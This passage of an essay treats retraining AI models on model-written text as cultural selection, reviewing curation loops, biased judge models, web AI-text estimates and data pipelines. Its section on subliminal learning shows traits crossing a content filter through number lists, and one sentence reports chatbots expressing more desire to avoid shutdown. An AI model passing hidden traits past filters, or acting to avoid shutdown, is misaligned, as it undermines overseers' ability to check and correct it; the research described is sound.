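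Whoever chooses the real data for the reference set determines the stable outcome in this loop, so the data is not a neutral anchor. In another test, Wei and colleagues assigned a collection cost to each class of picture and wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 per cent of the output. With a reference set designed to meet this target, the four classes had shares of 8.4 to 11.3 per cent after 20 rounds. With an evenly balanced set that cost slightly less, all four were below 8 per cent.

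Models may also train on one another's curated output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses this case, and Wei and colleagues summarise its conclusion as a warning that even well-intentioned curation may backfire when models interact.

### Judges with preferences of their own

Developers often replace human curators with reward models or language models that act as judges. These models can select for values that nobody intended. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested openly available reward models trained on common human preference datasets and found a clear left-leaning bias. The researchers then trained new reward models on datasets meant to capture only truth, including everyday and scientific facts, and found that these models also leaned left.

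A developer who filters text with such a "truth" model may therefore also favor left-leaning text and unintentionally move later models to the left. The finding doesn't show whether the lean comes from the datasets' subject matter, their wording, or something else.

Judge models may also prefer their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found a significant self-preference in GPT-4, even though nobody told the judges which texts were theirs. Models tended to give higher ratings to more predictable text, as measured by perplexity. In a training loop, such a judge would select for whatever is already common in its own output, as in conformist copying, and rare views and styles would be at a disadvantage whatever their merits.

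The bias can grow even without training. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models repeatedly scored and revised their own translations. Over ten iterations, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini increasingly overestimated how much their translations had improved, compared with a measure based on reference translations. The experiment didn't train a later model on these revisions, so it doesn't show whether a new generation would inherit the bias.

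### A preference hidden in numbers

A filter can also fail because the trait isn't visible in the text at all. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, which has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
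2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything besides three-digit numbers and the marks that separate them.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names the teacher's favorite animal far more often after training than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

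No single list mentions an animal, so the filter accepts all valid lists alike. Acceptance is therefore unrelated to the trait, and the selection term for the trait is zero, apart from chance. The trait is passed on in the copying step, through patterns spread over thousands of lists. Checking the same visible content more strictly wouldn't help, because every accepted list already meets the filter's criteria.

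Later experiments suggest that this channel is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The table shows how often Qwen mentioned wolves in its answers after training on 10,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The figure was 8.9 per cent before training.

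| LoRA rank | Same opening instructions in training and testing | Opening instructions removed for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The opening instructions were Qwen's standard ones, which name the model and its maker. Without them, the students hardly favoured wolves more than before. When the instructions named ChatGPT instead in both stages, up to 97.9 per cent of answers mentioned wolves. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights rather than using LoRA. The students did not pick up a preference for dolphins at any LoRA rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

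Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their conclusion is well supported for the open models they tested. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models. Many developers also use LoRA, and if their model picks up an unwanted trait, it makes little difference to them whether an artefact caused it.

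A filter that compares models instead of inspecting content may catch what a reader can't. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) identified the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. A developer needs access to both models to use such a filter.

These experiments show that removing every visible expression of a trait from the training data doesn't guarantee that the next model lacks it. But they all cover a single step from teacher to student, so they don't show that a hidden preference would survive ten generations. Its dependence on matching instructions suggests that it could easily disappear along the way.

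### Shifting values on purpose

Deliberate curation can still move a model's values in the intended direction. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), researchers continued training the early language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa on six partisan collections of news and social media posts. Left-leaning collections generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores social and economic views separately, and right-leaning ones moved them right. Social media shifted RoBERTa's social views by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News shifted its economic views more, by an average of 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for social media. A curator's choice between news and social media can therefore affect which values shift more, even when the sources have the same partisan lean.

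*PoliTune* (2024) used pairs of answers instead of whole collections. To make a right-leaning dataset, the researchers paired each right-leaning answer with an alternative from a language model instructed to support the Democratic party. Mistral-7B learned to prefer the right-leaning answer in each pair. It then scored further to the right on both the Political Compass and GPT-4's ratings.

Such measurements may overstate how deep the change goes. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 4,442 opinion questions and looked for cases where a model kept giving the same answer although others were plausible. Only about a quarter of these preferences persisted when the questions were placed in a different scenario. A model that answers one questionnaire differently after training may have acquired a new value or just learned how to respond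 to that kind of question.

Both experiments on political views also cover only one generation. The loops in which curators steered a model for many rounds mostly produced pictures, and the value being tested was a preference for aeroplanes or cats. These loops can't show whether a political or ethical disposition would persist in the same way.

If a model's values drift back towards some position during unfiltered training, a curator can hold them elsewhere only by continuing to curate. Suppose curation moves a model's political score 4 points from that position, and each later round of unfiltered training halves the distance. After three rounds, only half a point of the shift is left. If the curator instead adds 1 point by selection after each halving, the shift settles at 2 points, where selection adds as much as training removes.

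## Observations of the web and of developers' data pipelines

In a retraining experiment, researchers know which texts a model wrote and which filter those texts passed. On the public web, they have to estimate which texts a model wrote, and they can rarely observe the filtering. Developers know more about their own training data, but they publish only part of it.

### How much of the web models write

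In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran an AI-text detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that is a major source of training data. In July 2026, 10 per cent of the pages showed signs that a model had written or substantially edited them. The share was 35 per cent among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

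The lower figure is closer to what a developer would get from the latest snapshot, because it includes the older pages. Common Crawl also keeps its snapshots back to 2008, so human text stays available, and new pages add to it rather than replace it.

The Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots. It used the detector Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted any page that scored at least 0.2. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date in their code, so the 35 per cent figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which may not resemble the rest of the web.

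Open Pangram also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake. Such errors hardly affect the overall figure of 10 per cent, but they matter for university and government sites. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 9 per cent on .com sites. Up to half of the flagged .edu and .gov pages could be false alarms.

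As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 per cent of them. But most pages are human-written, so the detectors would often agree by chance. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, implying that the detectors would agree on about 90 per cent of pages by chance. If both detectors flagged pages equally often, they both flagged about 3.4 per cent of pages, and only one of them flagged another 4 per cent. They therefore disagreed on roughly half of the pages that either one flagged. They still flagged similar numbers of pages overall, so the trend is more reliable than the classification of any one page.

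Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at about 35 per cent, for websites that were new in mid-2025. They sampled the Internet Archive and tested the longest paragraph of each page. The two estimates are only partly independent, because both used a Pangram detector. Pangram gave Dolezal, Alam and colleagues a research grant to use it, though they say they chose the detector before applying.

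### What counts as mixed

Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, published a much higher figure. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) covers 900,000 English pages, one per site, that the company's crawler first detected in April 2025. Ahrefs' own detector classed 2.5 per cent as purely AI, 25.8 per cent as purely human and 71.7 per cent as a mixture. Ahrefs' *Everything your boss wants to know about AI search* (2025) reports an earlier sample of 770,000 pages, of which 78.4 per cent contained AI text in January. AI use is unlikely to have fallen in those three months, so the figure probably depends on the sample or the version of the detector.

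"Mixed" covers everything between the two extremes, and even a detector with a low error rate can put human pages in this category. Suppose a detector checks 20 passages on each page and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human passages. If the errors are independent, about a third of entirely human pages will have at least one flagged passage.

Law divides the mixed group into three bands: 25.86 per cent of pages have 11 to 40 per cent AI text, 20.50 per cent have 41 to 70, and 15.51 per cent have 71 to 99. There is no band for 1 to 10 per cent. Law presents these figures as shares of the mixed pages, but they may be shares of all pages. Pages with more than 40 per cent AI text, including the purely AI ones, make up 28 per cent of the sample in the first case and 39 per cent in the second. Either figure is close to the 35 per cent in the other two studies, so much of the difference between a third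 and three quarters may come from how much AI text each study required to count a page.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, gives a third kind of estimate, averaging the results of three detectors on 55,400 dated articles from Common Crawl. It estimates that AI wrote most of the text in about half of new articles, a share that has barely moved since early 2025. One detector labelled only 6.4 per cent of articles as mixed, and another found AI-assisted text in only 1.9 per cent. Detector results evidently differ on whether mixed pages are normal or rare. Graphite measured the detectors' error rates on articles from before ChatGPT and on articles that models wrote from summaries, but not on AI drafts that a person had edited.

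| Study | Pages | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | Score of at least 0.2 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages since ChatGPT | Score of at least 0.2 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI text | 50% |

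All of these shares are below the 90 per cent that Europol, the European Union's police agency, projected in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Pages that mix human and AI writing are the hardest to interpret as evidence about selection. A detector that looks only at wording could give the same score to a nurse's description of her own ward, tidied by a chatbot, and to a chatbot's article that a marketer retitled and posted, even though the nurse added information about the world and the marketer added almost none. None of these studies measured how much checking a person did before publishing, which is the most important missing measurement for a theory of curation.

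### Search engines as filters

Readers see only part of what models write. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14 per cent of the articles in Google's results, but only 7 per cent of those ranked first. It had written 18 per cent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity.

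Google's search results include articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people wrote, so comparing the results with new articles overstates any preference Google has for human writing. If half of new articles are AI-written but only 14 per cent of articles in search results are, this comparison makes a human article seem about six times as likely to appear as an AI-written one.

Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, compared pages by their share of AI text at several stages of Google search. Google had indexed 49 per cent of pages with little AI text and 40 per cent of pages with at least 80 per cent AI text. Heavily AI-written pages made up 8.4 per cent of results in first position, rising to 11.7 per cent in tenth. The biggest difference was in how often pages appeared in people's search results, with pages containing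 less than half AI text appearing two to three times as often as the rest.

These are correlations, and sites that publish a lot of AI text may also be newer or less trusted. Law thinks the main reason is that such pages are usually worse. Google's stated policy in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) fits that reading, since it prohibits mass-producing unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to the AI-generated answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

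Search ranking is only an indirect filter on training data. A crawler such as Common Crawl's can collect a page that Google shows to nobody, and the page can then enter a training set unless the developer removes it. Ranking affects later models mainly through people, who read, quote and imitate what they find.

### Wikipedia and arXiv

Some sites control what enters the record more directly. In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Editors voted 40 to 2 to tighten it in March 2026, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. The ban now also covers additions to existing articles, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they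 review the changes and the model adds no content.

The policy's stated reason is that model-written text often violates Wikipedia's core rules requiring neutral writing and verifiable sources. An editor also told 404 Media, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, that editors were struggling to keep up with the number of reports. German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

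These rules use a text's origin as a proxy for its quality. They exclude accurate model-written text along with inaccurate text, which makes sense if volunteers need much longer to check the text than a model needs to write it. The rules also help keep a common source of training data mostly human-written, to the extent that editors can recognise model-written text.

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has to cope with a flood of submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two new papers a month, a limit that Boboris calls a stopgap.

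A limit of this kind applies regardless of quality, but it makes an author with ten drafts choose among them. Some of the curation therefore passes from moderators to authors, who may choose their best papers or just the ones they finished first.

arXiv also suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked model output. The scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist. Such a high threshold protects innocent authors but lets through anyone who deletes the obvious signs. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

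Both sites have a publishing standard, in Riis's sense, whereas much of the web has none. But a standard keeps text deep only if the people enforcing it can tell which text meets it, and arXiv's moderators do not peer-review submissions.

### From model output to training data at DeepSeek

Developers apply stricter filters to the data they generate on purpose. One of the more detailed public accounts comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in its 2025 technical report on R1, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. R1 grew out of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had processed that text to reduce repetition while keeping it varied. The company then took these steps:

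1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long worked solutions. Models had written many of these, and human annotators had cleaned them up.
2. It trained the model further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
3. The improved model attempted a large set of problems several times each, and DeepSeek kept only correct attempts. For some problems that fixed rules couldn't mark, another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answer against a reference solution.
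4. DeepSeek discarded attempts that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 examples remained.
5. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For much of that earlier data, a previous DeepSeek model had written the answers and people had checked them.
6. It fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000 examples, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

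The filter in step 3 keeps correct solutions, and the filter in step 4 keeps readable ones, so an unusual but valid solution that switches between Chinese and English would be removed in step 4. Because step 6 started again from the base model, whatever the improved model had learned could reach R1 only through the text that passed both filters.

The human contribution is mostly in the base model's training text. Even if each of the 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens, they would equal about 0.05 per cent of that text. Model output can also enter the base model's training text by accident. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. One developer's data can therefore include model output that has passed several checks and some that has passed none, and a single figure for the synthetic share would not show this difference.

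### Whether deployed models have collapsed

Models have kept improving on tests despite their exposure to model-made data. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, were still rising in September 2026. The rise rules out a collapse severe enough to outweigh all other sources of progress, but it doesn't show that recursive training is harmless.

Computing power, algorithms, curation and the data all changed over the same period. Suppose the first three add 10 points a year to a model's score and contaminated text takes away 3. The score still rises by 7 points a year, so the loss goes unnoticed. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without filtering, using equal amounts of data and computing power. No developer has published such a comparison for a leading model.

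Benchmarks are also a poor test for loss of diversity. Most reward one correct answer, so they would not detect the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found when models had many attempts at each problem.

Published text gives some direct evidence of reduced variety. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between pairs of pages. The average similarity was 33 per cent higher among AI-generated or AI-assisted pages (0.070) than among the others (0.053). Pages were also more similar overall in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47). Part of the difference could come from subject matter, if people use AI more for some subjects than for others.

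They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. But they had only 33 monthly samples, so a correlation weaker than about 0.34 would not have counted as significant, and the correlation for style was 0.24. Their measure of style, which compares sets of three-character sequences, may also miss changes that other counts detect. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as common since early 2023 and Oxford commas 63 per cent more common.

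Neither study shows that models are losing variety from one generation to the next. A chatbot trained only on human text could still write more uniformly than people do, because its developers teach it a particular way of answering. Collapse would require that difference to grow as later models learn from earlier ones. The frequency of typical AI words, such as "delve" and "significant", rose from 12 to 28 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and late 2025, then fell to 26 in early 2026. People may have started to avoid these words, or newer models may use them less. A count of words on web pages can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is weak evidence of what any one model can write.

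A better test would be to give successive models the same open-ended prompts under the same settings and compare the range of their answers. Even a steady narrowing of that range would not prove that recursive training caused it, since developers also change how they fine-tune each model.

### Screening a corpus before training

Some researchers look for contamination in the training data instead of waiting for damage in the model. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of text rather than judging each document, so that errors on single documents can average out. The method needs no access to the model that wrote the text and no labelled examples of its output, but it does need a sample of text from before AI writing became widespread.

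SynthSentry combines three statistics. The first is the variety of words. The second measures how quickly the frequencies of short word sequences fall away, since models tend to use fewer rare ones. For the third, three small language models judge how predictable each document is. Earlier research suggests that they disagree less about AI text than about human text. If the statistics were uncorrelated, the score would be

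score = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations between the collection and the older text. Deviations of 1, 2 and 2 would give a score of 3. The full formula also adjusts for correlation, so that two statistics that measure nearly the same thing don't count twice.

The score ranked collections by how contaminated they were, and it worked almost as well on text from model families that weren't used to develop it. False alarms are harder to control because legal documents, medical notes and program code are naturally repetitive. With a simple threshold, the method raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. A threshold based on repeated samples of clean text from the same field brought the rate close to its target.

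A high score shows that a collection is unusual, but not why. Squaring removes the direction of each deviation, so an exceptionally rich vocabulary raises the score just as a poor one does. A curator would have to check the separate statistics to tell which it was. Human writing may also have changed since the reference sample was taken, partly because people pick up phrases from chatbots.

Myakala and colleagues tested the method only on small English collections. The synthetic text came from a single generation of models or from human-written templates, so the results can't show whether the score detects recursive training. Fine-tuning a model on contaminated text did not lower its accuracy, so they couldn't test whether removing suspicious text restores accuracy. They also warn that removing too much discards good data. The score doesn't measure correctness, so a collection of AI-written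 programs that passed every test could look as contaminated as one that nobody had checked.

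## Does curation do the work of selection in a dual-inheritance model?

Counts of AI-written pages measure how much text models produce, but don't explain why some of it stays in the record and some disappears. Selection would explain this, but it requires more than a filter. Lewens takes the requirements from Darwin, who applied them to words as well as animals. Parents must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must resemble them, whatever causes the resemblance. In a training loop, outputs must vary, some must last longer because of how they differ, and the next model's outputs must resemble those that lasted.

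### Variation and retention

A model that samples at random gives different answers to the same prompt, but a narrow filter can remove this variation. In the earlier example based on Qiao and colleagues' proof, the loop kept all its old data but added only the central half of each new batch. After ten rounds, the whole collection had 14 per cent of its original variance.

New variation doesn't have to come from people if the loop has a clear rule for success. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Unlike essay writing, Go has an exact rule for who has won. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people use, and then surpassed them. Human professionals' decisions, which had barely improved between 1950 and 2016,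 also improved suddenly after an earlier version, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Some of the players' new moves were unlike both earlier human play and the program's own innovations.

Differential retention is easy to establish when a test suite discards programs that fail, but harder to establish on the web. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, notes that researchers can identify cultural selection only if they can measure how much influence each item has, and that the answer may depend on when they measure it. A populist policy may appeal to people when they first hear it but not after they discuss it. Likewise, a false news story may spread for a week before its publisher withdraws it. If a crawler visits during that week, the story stays in the training data after it is gone from the web.

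### Resemblance with millions of parents

A model learns from millions of documents, so it is hard to say which ones its output descends from. Nettle cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that if there are too many parents, there are no parents. When every document influences every output a little, nobody can count the descendants of any one document, so the number of copies in the Price equation has no clear meaning.

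The averages still do. For a loop that trains only on filtered output,

change in mean = (mean of kept text − mean of all text) + (mean of new output − mean of kept text)

The first difference comes from the filter and the second from training. Developers can measure all three averages without tracing a single document.

Comparing a model trained on quality-filtered passages with one trained on randomly filtered passages shows how much of the quality filter's effect the next generation inherits. Suppose that a model's output scores 50 on average, that a quality filter keeps passages averaging 58, and that a model trained on those scores 54. Suppose also that a random filter keeps passages averaging 50, and that a model trained on those scores 47, so training lowers the score by 3 points even without selection. The two training sets differ by 8 points and the two new models by 7, so the next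 generation has inherited seven eighths of the difference that the quality filter made. Without the random filter for comparison, the drop from 58 to 54 would make it seem that copying had lost half of the 8-point gain.

Without such a control, close resemblance can be misleading. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, imagines a photocopier that makes every copy slightly too dark. After enough copies of copies the page is black, and the machine then copies it perfectly. A loop may look just as faithful once its text has settled into what the model tends to write anyway. A fairer test is how well the model reproduces text unlike what it tends to write.

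### The case for calling it selection

Several reviews already describe AI in terms of cultural selection. Brinkmann and colleagues compare RLHF to a class in which the model is a student who offers many solutions and people are the teachers who pick the best. They also count the curation of training data as a way for people to select machine behaviour. They tentatively conjecture that selection of machine-made content could become the main driver of cultural evolution. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying RLHF as cultural selection on AI. *Technohybridism* (2026) applies the idea to word meanings, with people and institutions selecting among variants that machines produce. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes language models and recommendation algorithms as automated filters that also recombine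 what they pass on.

These papers mostly offer frameworks for future research, so their agreement is not evidence. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) comes closer to a test. In an experiment and a simulation, human groups learned and preserved strategies that machines had discovered. For this to happen, people had to be able to learn the strategy and recognise its advantage, among other conditions. Visible success also mattered in the sorting experiment.

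A better argument is that the Price equation describes decay and improvement with the same two terms. A filter supplies the selection term and imperfect training supplies the copying term, so collapse and progress don't need separate theories. But Nettle accepts that the equation is a tautology, which restates a change that has already happened and doesn't predict the next one. Any loop with measurable parents and offspring will fit it, so the evidence has to come from the size of the selection term and from whether the loop's direction changes when the filter does.

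### When the model pulls harder than the filter

Dan Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and other attraction theorists doubt that selection explains much of human culture. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes their view that people rarely copy a story or custom faithfully enough for selection to work on it, and instead rebuild it each time. Hardly anyone repeats *Cinderella* word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur because they are easy to remember. The theorists call such stable forms attractors. They think a tradition survives because people's changes tend toward these forms, rather than because people choose among accurate copies.

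A language model could have attractors of its own. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, passed a story through a chain of 50 model agents without any filter. The story changed in bursts, then stayed close in meaning from about the 14th to the 41st generation. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" soon disappeared. In groups of ten agents, stories became more alike over ten generations, fastest when every agent could read every other agent's stories. Perez and colleagues call these results preliminary, and one chain getting stuck is only weak evidence of an attractor.

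Nettle shows how easily an observer could mistake attraction for selection. In three simulations, each generation of 1,000 singers learned songs from the previous one, with five teachers per singer. Songs became simpler over 20 generations in all three, along almost identical curves. In one, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. By the same logic, a training loop could lose variety even though its filter favours variety, if the model's tendency towards uniform output is strong enough.

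Mesoudi replies that selection and biased transformation both operate, in proportions that differ between domains. Some evidence suggests that larger populations develop technology faster, as we would expect under selection, while population size doesn't seem to matter for folk tales. Mesoudi also objects to drawing conclusions from transmission chains, because most give people nothing to choose between. Such chains can show that transformation can produce a pattern, but not that it outweighs selection in real cultures.

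Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured both transformation and selection in an experiment on people. Participants made stories more disgusting when they retold them, and also preferred to read the more disgusting ones. The same could happen in a loop where the generator and the judge have similar training. If the generator tends to write predictable text and the judge tends to rate such text higher, transformation and selection both make the text more predictable, and we can't tell from the trend alone how much each contributed.

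Selection can still matter when the pull is strong. Mesoudi cites a model in which selection determines the long-run outcome especially when biased transformation is strong. Suppose an AI model turns every news article into either a neutral summary or a lively story, whatever the original was like. Its rewriting eliminates the articles in between, but a filter that slightly favors summaries can still determine which of the two forms takes over.

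The dispute is partly about definitions. According to Acerbi and Mesoudi, Claidière and colleagues define attraction so broadly that selection becomes a special case of it. A filter would then be one more cause of attraction, and no experiment on filters could count against the theory. If attraction is defined more narrowly, to mean only that learners transform what they copy, the question is empirical. Kovač and colleagues' unfiltered loops on senators' tweets then look more like attraction, while loops with an accurate test of correctness look more like selection, at least until variation runs out.

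### Curators as breeders

A developer who filters training data has an aim, which natural selection lacks, so the closer parallel may be a breeder who decides which cows to keep. Artificial selection still meets all the conditions for selection, and Darwin used it to introduce natural selection. He also described unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals without intending to change the breed. A user who posts the best of five drafts does much the same, shaping future training data without intending to.

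A curator's aims affect how much selection can explain. Selection is interesting in theories of culture largely because it can produce a good design that nobody understood, such as the violin's sound holes. Curation explains less if the curator already had the answer. When a filter keeps the summaries that most resemble human-written ones, much of the improvement comes from the people who wrote the human summaries. But varied attempts and a reliable check have produced something new when a proof checker accepts a proof that nobody had found before.

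Human culture also depends on people's aims more than the contrast with breeding suggests. The Tukanoan people of Amazonia make bread from poisonous manioc tubers and wait two days before cooking it. Joseph Henrich made this a famous example of people copying a practice without knowing why it works. Lewens objects that blind copying can't explain how anyone arrived at an effective method, which also took judgement, careful learning and a general taste for fermented food. If selection is only one ingredient in human culture, a curator's foresight sets AI apart from human culture less than it first seems to.

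Curation, like breeding, can also produce unintended traits. Brinkmann and colleagues report that RLHF has led chatbots to endorse stronger political views and to express more desire to avoid shutdown. They also warn that people may favour models that tell appealing but false stories. The curator's standard may change too. Jansson argues that what people have already learned determines what they accept next. A judge model trained on filtered text could change in the same way, so the filter itself would also evolve.

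### Choosing among copies or changing the producer

Training alters the model that produces the text, whereas a breeder who keeps one cow and sells another alters neither. In this respect, training resembles guided variation, Boyd and Richerson's term for cultural change that comes from learning rather than from selection among copies. In guided variation, people improve what they have learned, by trial and error or by reasoning, and others copy the result without preferring one version to another.

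Acerbi and Mesoudi supply a way to tell the two apart. Selection needs variation in the population, while guided variation works even if everyone starts with the same thing. By this test, reinforcement learning from verdicts behaves like selection, since it stops when all attempts earn the same reward. The mathematics is also close. When a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, it gives each answer a score, which it converts into a probability. In the simplest version of this training, the average push on an answer's score is

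push = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

The replicator equation describes the loop in which users choose their favourite outputs. It has the same form, with fitness in place of reward and the expression divided by average fitness.

The match fails in a real neural network because the answers share weights. Rewarding one answer also changes the chances of answers the model never tried, whereas keeping one cow doesn't change the others. Wu and Raghunathan's experiment departs further from selection, because the model was given a verifier's comments on what to fix. That is guided variation by any definition, although the experiment also used selection by rewarding the final answer.

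The label can also depend on what we count. An AI agent may write a program, run the tests and revise it ten times before publishing. If we count drafts, the tests have rejected every draft but the last. If we count published programs, the tests have rejected none, and the agent has improved its work before passing it on. Mesoudi makes a similar point about people, whose preference for high payoffs can lead them either to copy successful neighbours or to improve their own methods. A verifier can drive both processes, so finding a verifier in a loop doesn't show which process is at work.

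### Weights as a second channel

Dual inheritance needs two channels, which here are text and weights. A developer can start each generation from the same weights, so that only text carries changes forward, or continue training the previous model, so that the weights carry them too. A third option is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one. If the new model trains only on the old one's answers, distillation uses the text channel, even though its purpose is to pass on what the old weights contain.

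| Experiment | Model at the start of each round or step | What carries changes forward |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, children's stories | New, untrained model | Text |
| Guo and colleagues, quality filter | Same base model | Text |
| Zhou and colleagues, video games | Same original model | Text |
| Perez and colleagues, retold stories | Same model, never retrained | Text |
| Egashira and colleagues, arithmetic | Model from the previous step | Weights |
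| Proskurina and colleagues, main version | Model from the previous round | Text and weights |

The experiments that pass on only text can test whether curation acts as cultural selection, but they can't test dual inheritance. Reinforcement learning can't test it either, because it usually passes on only the weights, discarding the attempts after using them to adjust the model.

Proskurina and colleagues come closest to comparing the channels. After five rounds of training on completed biographies, the gender gap was only slightly larger when the weights carried over than when each round restarted from the same model. Text alone seems to account for most of the increase, although the results were noisy. Neither version selected biographies for quality, so the comparison doesn't show whether a filter works differently when weights carry over.

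Weights that are kept and trained further are also an odd match for genes. Training on a text changes the weights, whereas reading a book doesn't change the genes a person passes on. A model that keeps training is therefore more like one person with a long memory than a line of descendants.

Selection among whole models is closer to the genetic case. Han and colleagues note that people shape machine behaviour by favouring some commercial or open-source models over others. Brinkmann and colleagues mention LLaMA, which attracted users partly because it was small and therefore cheap to run. When people choose a model for one trait, they also spread everything else in its weights. Suppose that two models each write half of all chatbot text, and that one hedges three times per page and the other once. The average is 2. If the first model's share rises to 80 per cent because it is cheaper, the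 average rises to 2.6. The Price equation counts this rise as selection on hedging, even though nobody chose the model for its hedging.

Han and colleagues add that two systems can behave alike for different internal reasons. A filter that checks only text can't tell them apart. The difference may matter later, when the same weights are used to answer an unfamiliar question.

Nettle would object to the term "dual inheritance" even for people. If people are what evolves, they don't acquire culture the way they inherit genes, because they argue, influence one another and change their minds throughout life. If songs are what evolves, people are only the environment in which songs spread. The same choice arises with AI. Documents can descend from documents, with models as their environment, and models can descend from models, with text as theirs. Coevolution between models and text may be a more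 accurate name, and Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe something similar in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They call AI both a mirror that researchers can use to measure culture and an engine that changes it, so they expect predictions of a culture's direction to become less reliable as models take a larger part in it.

### Predictions that could separate the accounts

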